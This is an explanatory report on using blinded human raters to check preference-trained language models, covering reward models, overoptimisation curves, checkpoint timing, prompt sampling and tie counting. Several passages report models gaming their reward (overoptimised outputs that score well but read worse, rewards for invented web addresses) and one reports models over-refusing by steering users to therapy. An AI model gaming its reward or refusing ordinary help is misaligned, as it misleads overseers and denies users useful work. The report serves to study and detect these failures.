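# Blinded human evaluation of model outputs in preference-based training

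## What blinded human evaluation is and why preference training needs it

In blinded human evaluation, people compare or score language model outputs without knowing which model wrote each one. Developers use it to check preference-based training, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people, or a model imitating people, prefer. In a small check for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three raters read 150 prompts, each with two anonymous responses marked A and B, and gave their preference. One response came from a model before reinforcement learning, and the other came from the same model afterwards. The team already had automatic scores for both versions and wanted to know how far to trust those scores.

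### How preference-based training works

A pretrained language model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which the model might continue with more questions about other capitals. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to imitate good responses to prompts. But imitation doesn't teach the model which of two passable answers is better, and people find it far easier to pick the better answer than to write one.

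So the team collects comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt with two or more responses and marks the best or ranks them all. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models and set the pattern for later work, contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The labels are only relative. As Lambert points out, every response may be wrong, in which case the label records the least bad one.

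Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the model produces, far more than people could supply. The team therefore trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which output a human would prefer. It assigns each response a number r, and the usual link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.5. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73, which means people are predicted to choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons. If the scores were equal, the prediction would be 50 of 100, and if A scored two points higher, it would be 88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeler's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler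 picked B, and the larger loss leads to a larger change in the scores.

Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself (the InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero). But the difference between two rewards does predict how often people will prefer one output to the other, and people can test that prediction.

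In the last stage the model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on. For InstructGPT the three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 training prompts, and the last set carried no human labels at all. The whole sequence goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

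Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The ideal solution to the penalised problem above has a known form: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale. Read backwards, that equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

r = β × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

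The last term is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap. The team can then compute the loss directly on the comparisons, and minimizing it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This method, DPO, needs no reinforcement learning loop. It still fits a reward to the same labels, but the reward is now implicit in the model.

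### The training score is a proxy

With either method, the number that improves during training is an estimate of how a particular group of labelers would have judged outputs like the ones they saw, but developers care whether the outputs are good for the people who will use them. The labelers may not want what the users want, the reward model may predict the labelers' judgments wrongly, and training moves the model towards outputs that no labeler has judged. Lambert distinguishes the resulting failure, overoptimisation, from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the higher reward no longer reflects better quality. Scoring fresh prompts with the same reward model will therefore catch overfitting but can miss overoptimisation entirely, so developers also need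 evidence from outside the training signal.

That signal now comes from a mixture of sources. Where a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem or code with unit tests, developers reward correctness directly. *RubricHub* (2026) notes that this approach requires a clear ground truth, which open-ended tasks lack. For those tasks, teams use human preferences, preferences from another language model (AI feedback), or rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as strongly dependent on the quality of whatever does the checking. Many recipes combine sources. The final training stage for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mixed checkable problems with preference reward models, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which checkable and rubric rewards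 together beat either alone.

Price largely determines the mix of human and AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while AI feedback costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. This matters for evaluation as well as training, because more data averages out noise but does not reduce a shared bias.

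Human judgment still matters where quality depends partly on what readers want. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained generators of rubrics for judging long research reports. Its main reward came from human preferences, and rewards from a language model served as auxiliary constraints. Automatic rewards are also spreading to matters of taste. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) used computed measures of visual quality as the reward for making slides, and both of its models improved on five of them. Because the models were trained on those measures, human evaluation is still needed to find out whether an audience would prefer the new slides.

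### Labels that train and scores that test

Preference-based training uses human judgment both as labels that change the model and as evaluation scores that affect decisions about it, such as whether to continue with a checkpoint (a saved version of the model at one point in training). The two uses are easy to confuse because in both, a person sees two responses on screen and clicks on one. Lambert observes that companies also show such side-by-side choices to ordinary users, sometimes to train future models and sometimes only to compare existing ones.

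Evaluation scores are usually win rates, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a model's output to a baseline's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used human-written summaries as the baseline. Its preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of comparisons, while a model ten times larger, trained only with supervised learning, won 43%. Both figures came from human raters rather than the reward model, so they can be used to check the reward model.

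When the same people label the training data and evaluate the finished model, any preference they express in the labels also affects their evaluations, so the model scores well for having learned it. InstructGPT, for example, hedged too much, and its developers suspected this was because they had instructed labelers to reward epistemic humility. Labelers following those instructions would presumably also count the hedging as a merit when evaluating the model.

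OpenAI's researchers tested for this effect by hiring a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, since their main evaluation used the same team of about 40 contractors that had produced it. The new labelers also strongly preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3. The researchers also split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop is reassuring, but the new labelers came from the same vendors as the original team and may have been much like them.

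The meaning of a win rate also depends on whose preferences the labels represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) classes the InstructGPT labelers as an extension of the designers, because OpenAI wrote their instructions, answered their questions about edge cases and selected them partly for agreement with its own researchers. A high win rate from such a group is good evidence that the model does what its designers wanted, but weaker evidence that it does what other people want.

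An independent rater is one who supplied no training data, did not build the model and has no stake in the result. Independence protects against circularity and against raters scoring the model as well as they hope it performs. The same applies to automatic evaluators, since a reward model used in training cannot also provide an independent evaluation of the result. *ArcANE* (2026), on role-playing agents, used one language model to compute the reward and a different one to evaluate the result. This removes the most direct circularity, although two language models can still share a bias.

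Prompts need the same separation. The team keeps held-out prompts out of every stage of training and uses them only for evaluation, so that it doesn't mistake a model's familiarity with a prompt for skill. Removing exact duplicates is not enough, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. The InstructGPT team therefore split its data by customer, so that nobody with prompts in the training set had any in the test set. Public prompts carry an extra risk because they may already appear in training datasets. The team behind Tülu 3, an open model, searched popular training datasets for long runs of text shared with evaluation prompts, and Lambert reports that it found matches, including in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

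A study can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), on image generators, kept the measure used as the training reward separate from three automatic evaluators reserved for testing. Its human comparison used 30 held-out prompts from the test set, but one person, an author of the paper, judged each comparison. Because the rater was not independent, the human result deserves less weight than the phrase "human evaluation" might suggest.

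### What blinding adds

Even an independent rater with fresh prompts can be biased by knowing which model produced a response. A rater who knows that response B comes from the newer model, for example, may look harder for its strengths. Clinical researchers call this ascertainment bias, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, guidance on writing protocols for randomised trials, warns of it particularly for subjective outcomes such as quality of life. The quality of an essay or advice is at least as subjective. In a blinded evaluation, the rater does not know which model or training condition produced an output, so expectations about the models cannot influence the rating.

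Blinding needs to hide more than the model's name. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored 50 pairs of responses in random order. The researchers concealed the model, the experimental condition, the origin of each text, its automatic scores and the other raters' verdicts. Automatic scores and other raters' verdicts need hiding even when the source is secret, because a rater who sees them is no longer giving an independent opinion.

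Medicine also shows how loosely people use the word "blinded". *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials from high-impact journals. In 44, the researchers reported that the people measuring outcomes were blind to treatment, yet 39% of the studies didn't adequately explain how the blinding worked. The review treats this as serious because earlier research had found exaggerated treatment effects when assessors were not blind.

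*SPIRIT 2025* lists data analysts separately from outcome assessors among the groups that a trial can blind, and the same distinction applies to model evaluation. After the ratings come in, an analyst has to decide how to count ties, which careless raters to drop and how to treat a response that was cut off partway. An analyst who knows which ratings belong to the new model can settle each doubtful case in its favour without being dishonest. To prevent this, a colleague can replace the model names with arbitrary codes and keep the key until those decisions are final.

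Blinding the analyst does not remove bias already present in the ratings. *Feasibility of Repeated Patient-Reported Outcome Collection and Trial Design Implications* describes a pilot trial of care for adolescents with heart disease in which the statistician did not know who had received which care, but the patients who filled in the questionnaires did. The paper acknowledges that response bias could not be ruled out for this reason. The equivalent for a language model would be hiding the model names from the analyst after the raters had already seen them. It is therefore worth checking who was blinded when a team reports a "blinded" evaluation.

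## When during training to bring in human raters

Reinforcement learning updates a model thousands of times. A reward model can score any of the resulting versions with almost no effort, but human raters can judge only a few. An early evaluation reveals little because the model has barely changed, but by the time of a late one, the team may already have used most of its compute making the model worse. The best time to bring in raters depends on how far training can go before the reward and human preference diverge, which a few experiments have measured.

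### How preference rises and then falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation models against a single reward model and varied how hard they optimised each one by changing β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with human-written summaries of the same Reddit posts.

Under light optimisation the summaries improved, as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, the labelers' preference for them fell short of the prediction and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

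At the far end of the curve, a few minutes of reading is enough to reject the outputs without a rating study. The team printed samples from a model that had reached a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. The model turned a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics into "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and the other samples end in pleas such as "pls halp". Blinded comparison is more useful earlier, when the outputs still read well but raters have begun to prefer them less.

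Teams can easily misjudge how far a given β will let the model move. Three models trained against the same reward model with β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 reached KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, so halving β multiplied the divergence by five. Teams should therefore track the KL divergence directly rather than infer it from β.

The KL penalty is meant to keep outputs near those the reward model has seen and to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, but it may be too weak to do either. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001, and divergences typically stayed below 100. The penalty was therefore typically worth less than 0.1 points of reward, and a full 0.1 points would move a predicted preference only from 50% to about 52.5%. They suspected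 that the penalty might be unnecessary. A penalty that small gives no reason to postpone a human check.

Quality can also follow patterns other than a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model's score were always wrong by the same constant, it would still rank every output correctly, and picking the highest-scoring output would do no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds. The paper cites an analysis of methods that select among finished outputs, in which quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A single human check can't distinguish these cases. Rating the starting model and two checkpoints is about the minimum needed to show a direction, and even then a dip may be temporary.

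Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds it across RLHF, DPO and selection at inference time, and reports that it can begin before the first epoch ends. Waiting until after the first epoch to check for it is therefore not a safe default.

### Comparing snapshots from one run

Stiennon and colleagues needed a separate training run for each strength of optimisation. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, instead saved snapshots of a model at various points in one run and had crowdworkers compare them. Each worker talked with two snapshots at once. At every turn, the worker picked the better of the two responses, and the conversation continued from there. The team converted the win rates into Elo scores, a rating scale borrowed from chess, and compared these with the scores its preference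 model (its name for a reward model) had predicted.

Crowdworkers found that the model improved a good deal during training, but considerably less than the preference model had predicted. This result is milder than the collapse in the summarisation experiment, and it is probably closer to what a team will see in practice.

In an appendix, the team found that much of the gap arose because the predictions and the crowdworkers' comparisons used different kinds of conversations, which the preference model scored differently. The team had been testing the more obvious explanation, that the model had learned to exploit the preference model. To produce the predictions, it had given each snapshot an existing conversation written by other models and scored only the response that the snapshot added at the end. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the competing snapshots had written all of the assistant's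 turns.

To separate the causes, the researchers ran the preference model on the same conversations that the crowdworkers had judged. Distribution shift, the change in the conversations being scored, accounted for a significant proportion of the discrepancy. They also considered whether the formula for converting scores to win rates contributed. If snapshot A scores two points above B, and B two points above C, the formula predicts that A beats B 88% of the time and C 98% of the time, but human preferences need not add up this way. To test a related possibility, they recomputed the Elo scores from the preference model's picks in each pair, ignoring the size of its scores. This made little difference. The remaining gap between the preference model's picks and the workers' picks on the same conversations is the better estimate of overoptimisation.

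Any team can copy this step with little extra work. When human preference falls short of the predicted win rate, the team should first run the reward model on the exact outputs that the raters saw. If the gap closes, the training prompts don't resemble the evaluation prompts, and the team needs better prompts. If the gap remains, the reward model is scoring the new outputs inaccurately, and more training against it is a bad idea.

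Bai and colleagues added the model comparisons to their training data, so the same judgments helped to measure the models and to build later ones. They also threw out comparisons in which the worker was unsure. Both choices make sense for collecting labels, but they weaken the study as an independent check on the models.

An average over all prompts can also hide over-optimisation on some of them. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained models told users to seek therapy or professional help at any sign of displeasure. The team concluded that it had over-optimised for harmlessness while under-optimising for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn, so training stopped producing useful gains in harmlessness first. One checkpoint can therefore be overtrained on sensitive questions and undertrained on ordinary ones, and a team that expects this should look at the two kinds of prompt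 separately when deciding whether to bring in human raters.

### Cheaper warnings from a second reward model

Bai and colleagues regarded snapshot comparisons as the rigorous test but found them slow and expensive, so they also built a substitute. They split their preference data in half and trained a preference model on each half. The train preference model supplied the reward, while the test preference model only scored the results. As long as both models gave the new outputs similar scores, the improvement did not depend on quirks of one half of the data.

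The two scores agreed closely early in training and then diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. In the run they highlight, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. They repeated the comparison with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger preference models were more robust.

The drawback of the split is that only half of the labels guide the training. In the summarisation work, doubling the data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so the loss in accuracy may be small, although it could differ for another task.

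The more serious limitation is that the two halves come from the same people, who followed the same instructions. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. That preference would appear in both halves, both preference models would learn it, and a model that invented addresses would score well on each. The two scores would never separate. The authors themselves call these experiments inconclusive for this reason. A widening gap between the scores is good evidence of trouble, but continued agreement is only weak evidence that all is well. (Human raters from the same pool might miss the invented addresses as well, which is one more reason to recruit different ones.)

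Most research on overoptimisation replaces human labelers altogether. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied what happens when a team repeatedly collects new preferences on its latest model, retrains the reward model and trains the language model again. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labelers as the "gold" standard. The language model had 410 million parameters and was trained against reward models with 70 or 160 million.

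The number of judgments needed would explain this choice. The team scored responses to 2,000 instructions every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run, which makes 40,000 judgments for one round of one run, and most of their settings called for four rounds and eight repetitions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Later rounds reduced this overoptimisation, especially when the team pooled all the preference data collected so far, but the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

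These are the most detailed curves available for repeated training, and their general shape agrees with the 2020 results from human labelers. But they measure how a small reward model departs from a larger one. If both models share an error, the simulation counts that error as quality. The figure of 200 therefore does not establish a safe limit for a real model judged by people.

### How teams divide the work

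Large developers mostly use automatic scoring during development and bring in human raters at later stages. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 describes five successive versions of its RLHF model. Within each round, the team compared ablations (experimental variants that differ in some ingredient) by their reward-model scores, which was fast and cheap, then validated major versions with human evaluations. Google's 2024 report on the first Gemma models describes a similar approach. The team used a capable model as an automatic rater while tuning training settings, and ran human studies on the final release candidates.

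More recent reports keep the division but give automatic evaluation a larger share. For multilingual work, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes adjusting the prompts of automatic evaluations until the results agreed well with human evaluations, which allowed faster iteration. Human raters compared whole stages of training. The model after RLHF beat the model before it by 16 to 9, or in 64% of the comparisons that had a winner. Raters also assessed at least one finer choice, a new way of selecting training prompts. This raised the win rate on one automatic benchmark by 7% and human satisfaction by 1.3 to 2.0%, so the benchmark alone might have led a team to expect a larger improvement.

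*Command A* (2025) describes a model that Cohere built by averaging several specialised models. Averaging takes little time, so Cohere can produce candidates much faster than it can evaluate them. About 500 separate metrics informed the final model, and the report calls evaluation a significant bottleneck. Human raters compared Command A with rival models. For safety, Cohere relied mainly on automatic evaluation because it was faster and cheaper, and used human labels to make sure the automatic evaluations matched human judgment.

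Smaller teams may have no staged human evaluation, or may arrange it differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a complete recipe with no new human annotation. During RLHF, its developers tracked the training reward, a reward-model score on held-out prompts and average response length. Tracking length is sensible because a model can often earn reward by writing more, and they also added a length penalty. But all three measures can look good while the model overoptimises, so they cannot replace human preferences.

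*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, reversed the usual order by using human rating only early in training. The first author blindly compared outputs from the model after one and after three passes through the supervised training data, on 30 prompts. For the final choice between checkpoints, an automatic judge made the comparisons under a rule that the team had fixed beforehand. The paper acknowledges that no person rated the released model at scale. A comparison by one author on 30 prompts can establish only a large difference, and the later decision mattered more.

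Academic papers tend to bring in human raters only at the end. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trained a model to write research reports, used language models for both the reward and the evaluation, and recognised that its gains might reflect adaptation to a particular kind of judge. It therefore added a blinded human comparison of 30 pairs of reports, with three evaluators for each pair, and presents the result as a check on direction only. That seems the right weight to give it. A check at this stage can support or undermine a finished result, but it comes too late to change the training.

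The staged approach assumes that automated scores rank the ablations roughly as people would. That may not hold, because choosing by a proxy score is itself a form of optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues found this with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N summaries and the reward model picks one. At the same average reward, labelers judged the picked summaries about as good as those from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Picking the best of twenty ablations by reward could plausibly favour whichever one exploits the reward model most. So when a team sends its winner to human raters, I expect it would gain from also sending a variant that scored slightly lower but stayed closer to the starting model.

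### Choosing the moment

A human check is cheapest after a pilot run, before the team commits to a larger one. The check described at the start of this report, with three raters and 150 prompts, needed 450 judgments. At one to ten dollars each, in line with Lambert's estimates, they would cost $450 to $4,500. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their larger model with reinforcement learning, which would cost around $15,000 at an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour, and current runs can be far larger. In the 150-prompt check, raters preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, by majority vote, and the rest were ties. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* calls this a diagnostic check, which is the kind a pilot needs.

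A pilot can mislead, however. A short one may end before the model reaches the point where preference falls, and the larger run will then pass that point unobserved. One that uses a smaller reward model may overoptimise sooner than the full run would. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made their small models worse on many standard tests and their large ones better, and they warned against extrapolating from small models alone. A good pilot uses the reward model intended for the full run and deliberately trains for longer than seems wise, so that raters can see the decline if there is one.

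Checks at fixed intervals are easy to plan and do not depend on an automatic score to detect problems. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and often had several in front of crowdworkers at once, so they collected comparisons between models as part of ordinary data collection. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping after several consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint so far. In its simulator, this rule cut short only 1.5% of healthy runs, but the simulator assumed simple, independent noise. Human panels fit that assumption less well, since raters can change their standards over time. Stiennon and colleagues included the same comparison, their supervised baseline against the human-written summaries, in most batches so that they could tell from a shift in the result if the labelers had changed.

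The drawback of a calendar is that a model doesn't change at a steady rate. A KL budget ties the checks to how far the model has moved. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence:

reward gain ≈ c × √KL

where c is a constant for the run. The explanation is that the KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the model, while reward grows in direct proportion to the change. To double the gain in reward, the model has to go to four times the divergence. A team could therefore schedule checks at divergences of 4, 16 and 36, where the predicted gains stand in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, and each check would test a similar step in claimed improvement.

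A divergence budget from one project does not carry over to another. Divergence adds up over every token of a response, so a budget that suits 48-token summaries would be far too small for long essays. It also depends on the method used. Best-of-N sampling has a divergence of about log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.2 for the best of 512 summaries, whereas the final summarisation models trained by reinforcement learning reached 14 and 18. At equal reward, reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting model for about the same quality. Each team therefore has to find its own budget, and the pilot run is the natural place to do it.

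The remaining option is to wait until automatic scores diverge, for instance when a test preference model falls behind the train one, or when two judges disagree about which model is better. This reserves human effort for cases that automatic scores can't settle. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning on image generators beats generating 16 images with the original model and keeping the best. On the same prompts, the trained model scored about 10 points higher on two automatic measures, but best-of-16 scored 3.5 points higher on a third. Human raters favoured the trained model by 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 11.1.

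Those labels came from a second human check. The team had decided to run the first only after seeing its main result, when some of the images already had labels, so for the second it wrote and time-stamped a new plan and generated new images for all 398 prompts. Anyone who calls in raters because of a surprising score is in the same position, and a result that others can trust is worth the extra work of fixing a plan and then generating new outputs. The larger problem with waiting for scores to diverge is that errors the scorers share never cause divergence. So although divergence is a good reason to add a human check, agreement between scores is a poor reason to skip it.

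Overall, the evidence favours human checks on the pilot and the final candidate whatever the automatic scores show, with extra checks when those scores diverge. Between the pilot and the final candidate, the team should save checkpoints at planned KL divergences. Raters can then evaluate outputs from earlier versions of the model weeks later instead of during training, which is not possible if the team keeps only the latest version.

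Later checks also tend to be harder. Bai and colleagues' final preference model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on responses from their earliest models and 67% on responses from their latest, improved models. They took this as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart. If people also find them harder to tell apart, a check late in training will need more judgments to detect a difference of the same practical importance.

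Finding a problem late wastes compute, and further training may not fix it. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting each round of training from the original supervised model with continuing from the latest one. The restarted models improved from round to round. The continued models overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a newly trained reward model. Blending the latest model with an earlier version helped on average but did not rescue the worst cases. This was a simulation with small models, but it suggests that a team that discovers overoptimisation late should expect to go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose everything it has built on later ones.

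## Choosing the prompts, the baseline and the question put to raters

A win rate depends on which prompts the team uses, what it compares the new model with and what it asks raters to decide. Any of these can change the win rate by more than the training did. The team should settle these choices in writing before it generates any outputs, while nobody knows which would favour the new model.

### Sampling the prompts

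The best source of prompts is what people will ask the model. Daynauth and Mars (2024), in *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences*, used four features of Myca, a task-management app, including a morning pep talk and a message for users who had finished the day's tasks. A team with usage logs can sample prompts from them at random, but the sample will contain few rare requests, even those where a mistake would be serious. If medical questions make up 2% of use, a random sample of 200 prompts will include about four.

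Stratified sampling solves this problem. The team sorts prompts into groups by task and difficulty, decides how many it wants from each group, and draws that many at random. For example, it could draw 40 medical questions, report their win rate separately, and still weight them at 2% in the overall figure.

Separate figures for each type of prompt also show uneven training of the kind Bai and colleagues found. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compared an English model after RLHF with the supervised model it started from. On harmlessness prompts, raters preferred the trained model in 62% of cases and the starting model in 5%. On helpfulness prompts, the split was 44% to 30%. If each tie counts as half a win, the trained model's win rates are about 78% and 57%, so its overall win rate could fall anywhere between them depending on the mix of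 prompts.

Very easy prompts produce ties, and so do prompts that neither model can handle. Someone who has not seen either model's outputs should grade the difficulty. If "hard" prompts are defined as the ones the starting model got wrong, any new model will appear to have improved, because some of those failures were bad luck and the starting model itself would do better on a second try.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends diverse prompts for learning how a model will do in deployment and curated prompts for detecting small differences on a limited budget. Lee compared Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two models, with MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions. Preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. MT-Bench's advantage is less clear in the win rates. Among the model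 pairs with the most votes, the median distance of the win rate from 50% was 32 points on Arena and 29 on MT-Bench, although the two sets of pairs were different. A decision about scaling should rest mainly on realistic prompts, with a curated set as a supplement.

Lee also proved that when every type of prompt is about equally informative, no other way of dividing the judgments does substantially better in the worst case than dividing them in proportion to use. Including extra medical questions therefore helps to measure the difference on medical questions, but it usually won't help to detect an overall difference.

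The team then checks the evaluation prompts for overlap with every dataset used in training, including the preference comparisons and the reinforcement learning prompts. A search for long runs of shared text, like the Tülu 3 team's, will miss paraphrases. To find those, the team can use a text-embedding model, which places passages with similar meanings close together, and read the training prompts closest to each evaluation prompt. Evaluation prompts written after the training data was frozen are even less likely to overlap with it.

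Held-out prompts also become a less reliable test with repeated use. Each time the team reads the results and adjusts its training, it fits the model a little more closely to those prompts, even though the model never trains on them. A team with 600 suitable prompts might use 200 for the pilot and 200 for later checks, and leave the last 200 unopened until it tests the final candidate. It should draw all three sets at once from the same groups, so that a change in the win rate between rounds doesn't come from a change in the mix of prompts.

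### Choosing the baseline

For a pilot run, the natural baseline is the starting model. The trained model differs from it only in the training under test, so a win is direct evidence that the training improved the outputs on these prompts, though the outputs may still be poor. Zheng and colleagues also compared their models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF cut the share of comparisons the English model lost from 45% to 24%, but the trained models still did worse than ChatGPT.

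Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one shows whether the latest stretch of training helped. But even if every checkpoint beats the one before it, the newest may not beat the starting model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language models acting as judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Human preferences can also form such loops, for example if each checkpoint is slightly more thorough than the last until the newest is tediously long. Including the starting model in every round is therefore worthwhile.

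A win over a competitor's model matters for selling a product, but it is weak evidence about the training method. The competitor's model may differ in size or training data, or it may have a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message).

The quality of human-written baselines varies. Stiennon and colleagues found that on a popular dataset of news articles, labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written reference summary, so beating those references would prove very little. Professional work can also fall short of current models. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score ten English-to-Japanese translations of the same material. When raters saw one translation at a time, the human translation came fifth, behind four AI systems. The team should find out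 who wrote the human baseline, and under what conditions, before treating it as a standard.

When several candidates are compared with the same baseline, the baseline's strength also affects the ranking. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline for all the others, with language models as judges. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, the strongest model, o3, beat every other model, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. The ranking with o3 as the baseline had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible pairings, compared with 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model.

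Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using the natural baseline if there is one, and otherwise comparing every pair if there are only two or three models. A team testing one pilot can use the starting model as the baseline. A team ranking five training variants should also compare the leading variants directly, because comparisons with a starting model that loses to all of them will not distinguish well between them.

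### Generating the outputs

Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token. The best temperature for an evaluation is the one users will get. Stiennon and colleagues used zero for every model because it gave better summaries, while Zheng and colleagues used 0.8 and kept the length limit and repetition penalty the same throughout.

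A generation setting alone can produce a large win. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of BlenderBot, an early chatbot, with identical weights. One had to write at least 20 tokens per reply and the other had no minimum. Raters who read whole conversations preferred the version with the minimum 77% of the time. A team that changed such a setting between the starting model and the trained one could mistake its effect for an improvement from training. The system prompt should stay the same for this reason as well.

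One response per prompt is usually enough, because a new prompt adds more information than a second response to an old one. Nobody should choose among several responses, and the team should regenerate a response only after a technical failure defined beforehand. The team also needs a rule for rating refusals. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, gave every refusal the lowest rating. Only 82 of their 29,140 ratings were for refusals, but leaving them out would have reduced Claude's average shortfall on safety questions from 46.1% to 43.8%. In a pairwise comparison, raters can judge a refusal like any other response, since refusing is sometimes the right answer.

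### Asking for a judgment

Teams can put the question to raters in several formats, and many studies combine them.

| Format | What it measures well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two outputs | Overall preference, quickly | Raters guess when they see no difference |
| Choice with ties | How often raters notice a difference | Raters vary in how readily they call a tie |
| Graded preference ("slightly" or "clearly" better) | The size of a difference | Raters disagree about what "slightly" means |
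| Likert scale (such as 1 to 7) for each output | Whether an output is good enough | Standards drift, and scores bunch together |
| Separate axes, such as accuracy and tone | Which quality changed | A good overall impression raises every score |
| Rubric items | Requirements known in advance | Raters cannot credit anything the list omits |
| Marking errors | The location and severity of faults | It is slow and gives little credit for insight |

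Ties are common enough to affect the result. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, counted them in 29.4% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to allow them. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated 10,000 experiments in which a "no preference" answer gave half a vote to each side. Allowing that answer narrowed the confidence intervals but biased the estimates unless the analysis modelled how people choose ties. In a pilot, the share of ties can help decide whether to proceed to a larger run, since a model that raters can rarely tell from its predecessor may not justify one.

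The way ties are counted can change the reported win rate a lot. The 150-prompt check from the start of this report had 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses. Counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 71%, while discarding ties gives 85%. Both figures are correct, but only the second would pass a gate set at 75%.

The wording of the tie option also matters. Daynauth and Mars let raters choose "About the Same" when the responses were equal or when neither was satisfactory. A tie in their data could therefore mean two good responses or two bad ones, which call for opposite decisions.

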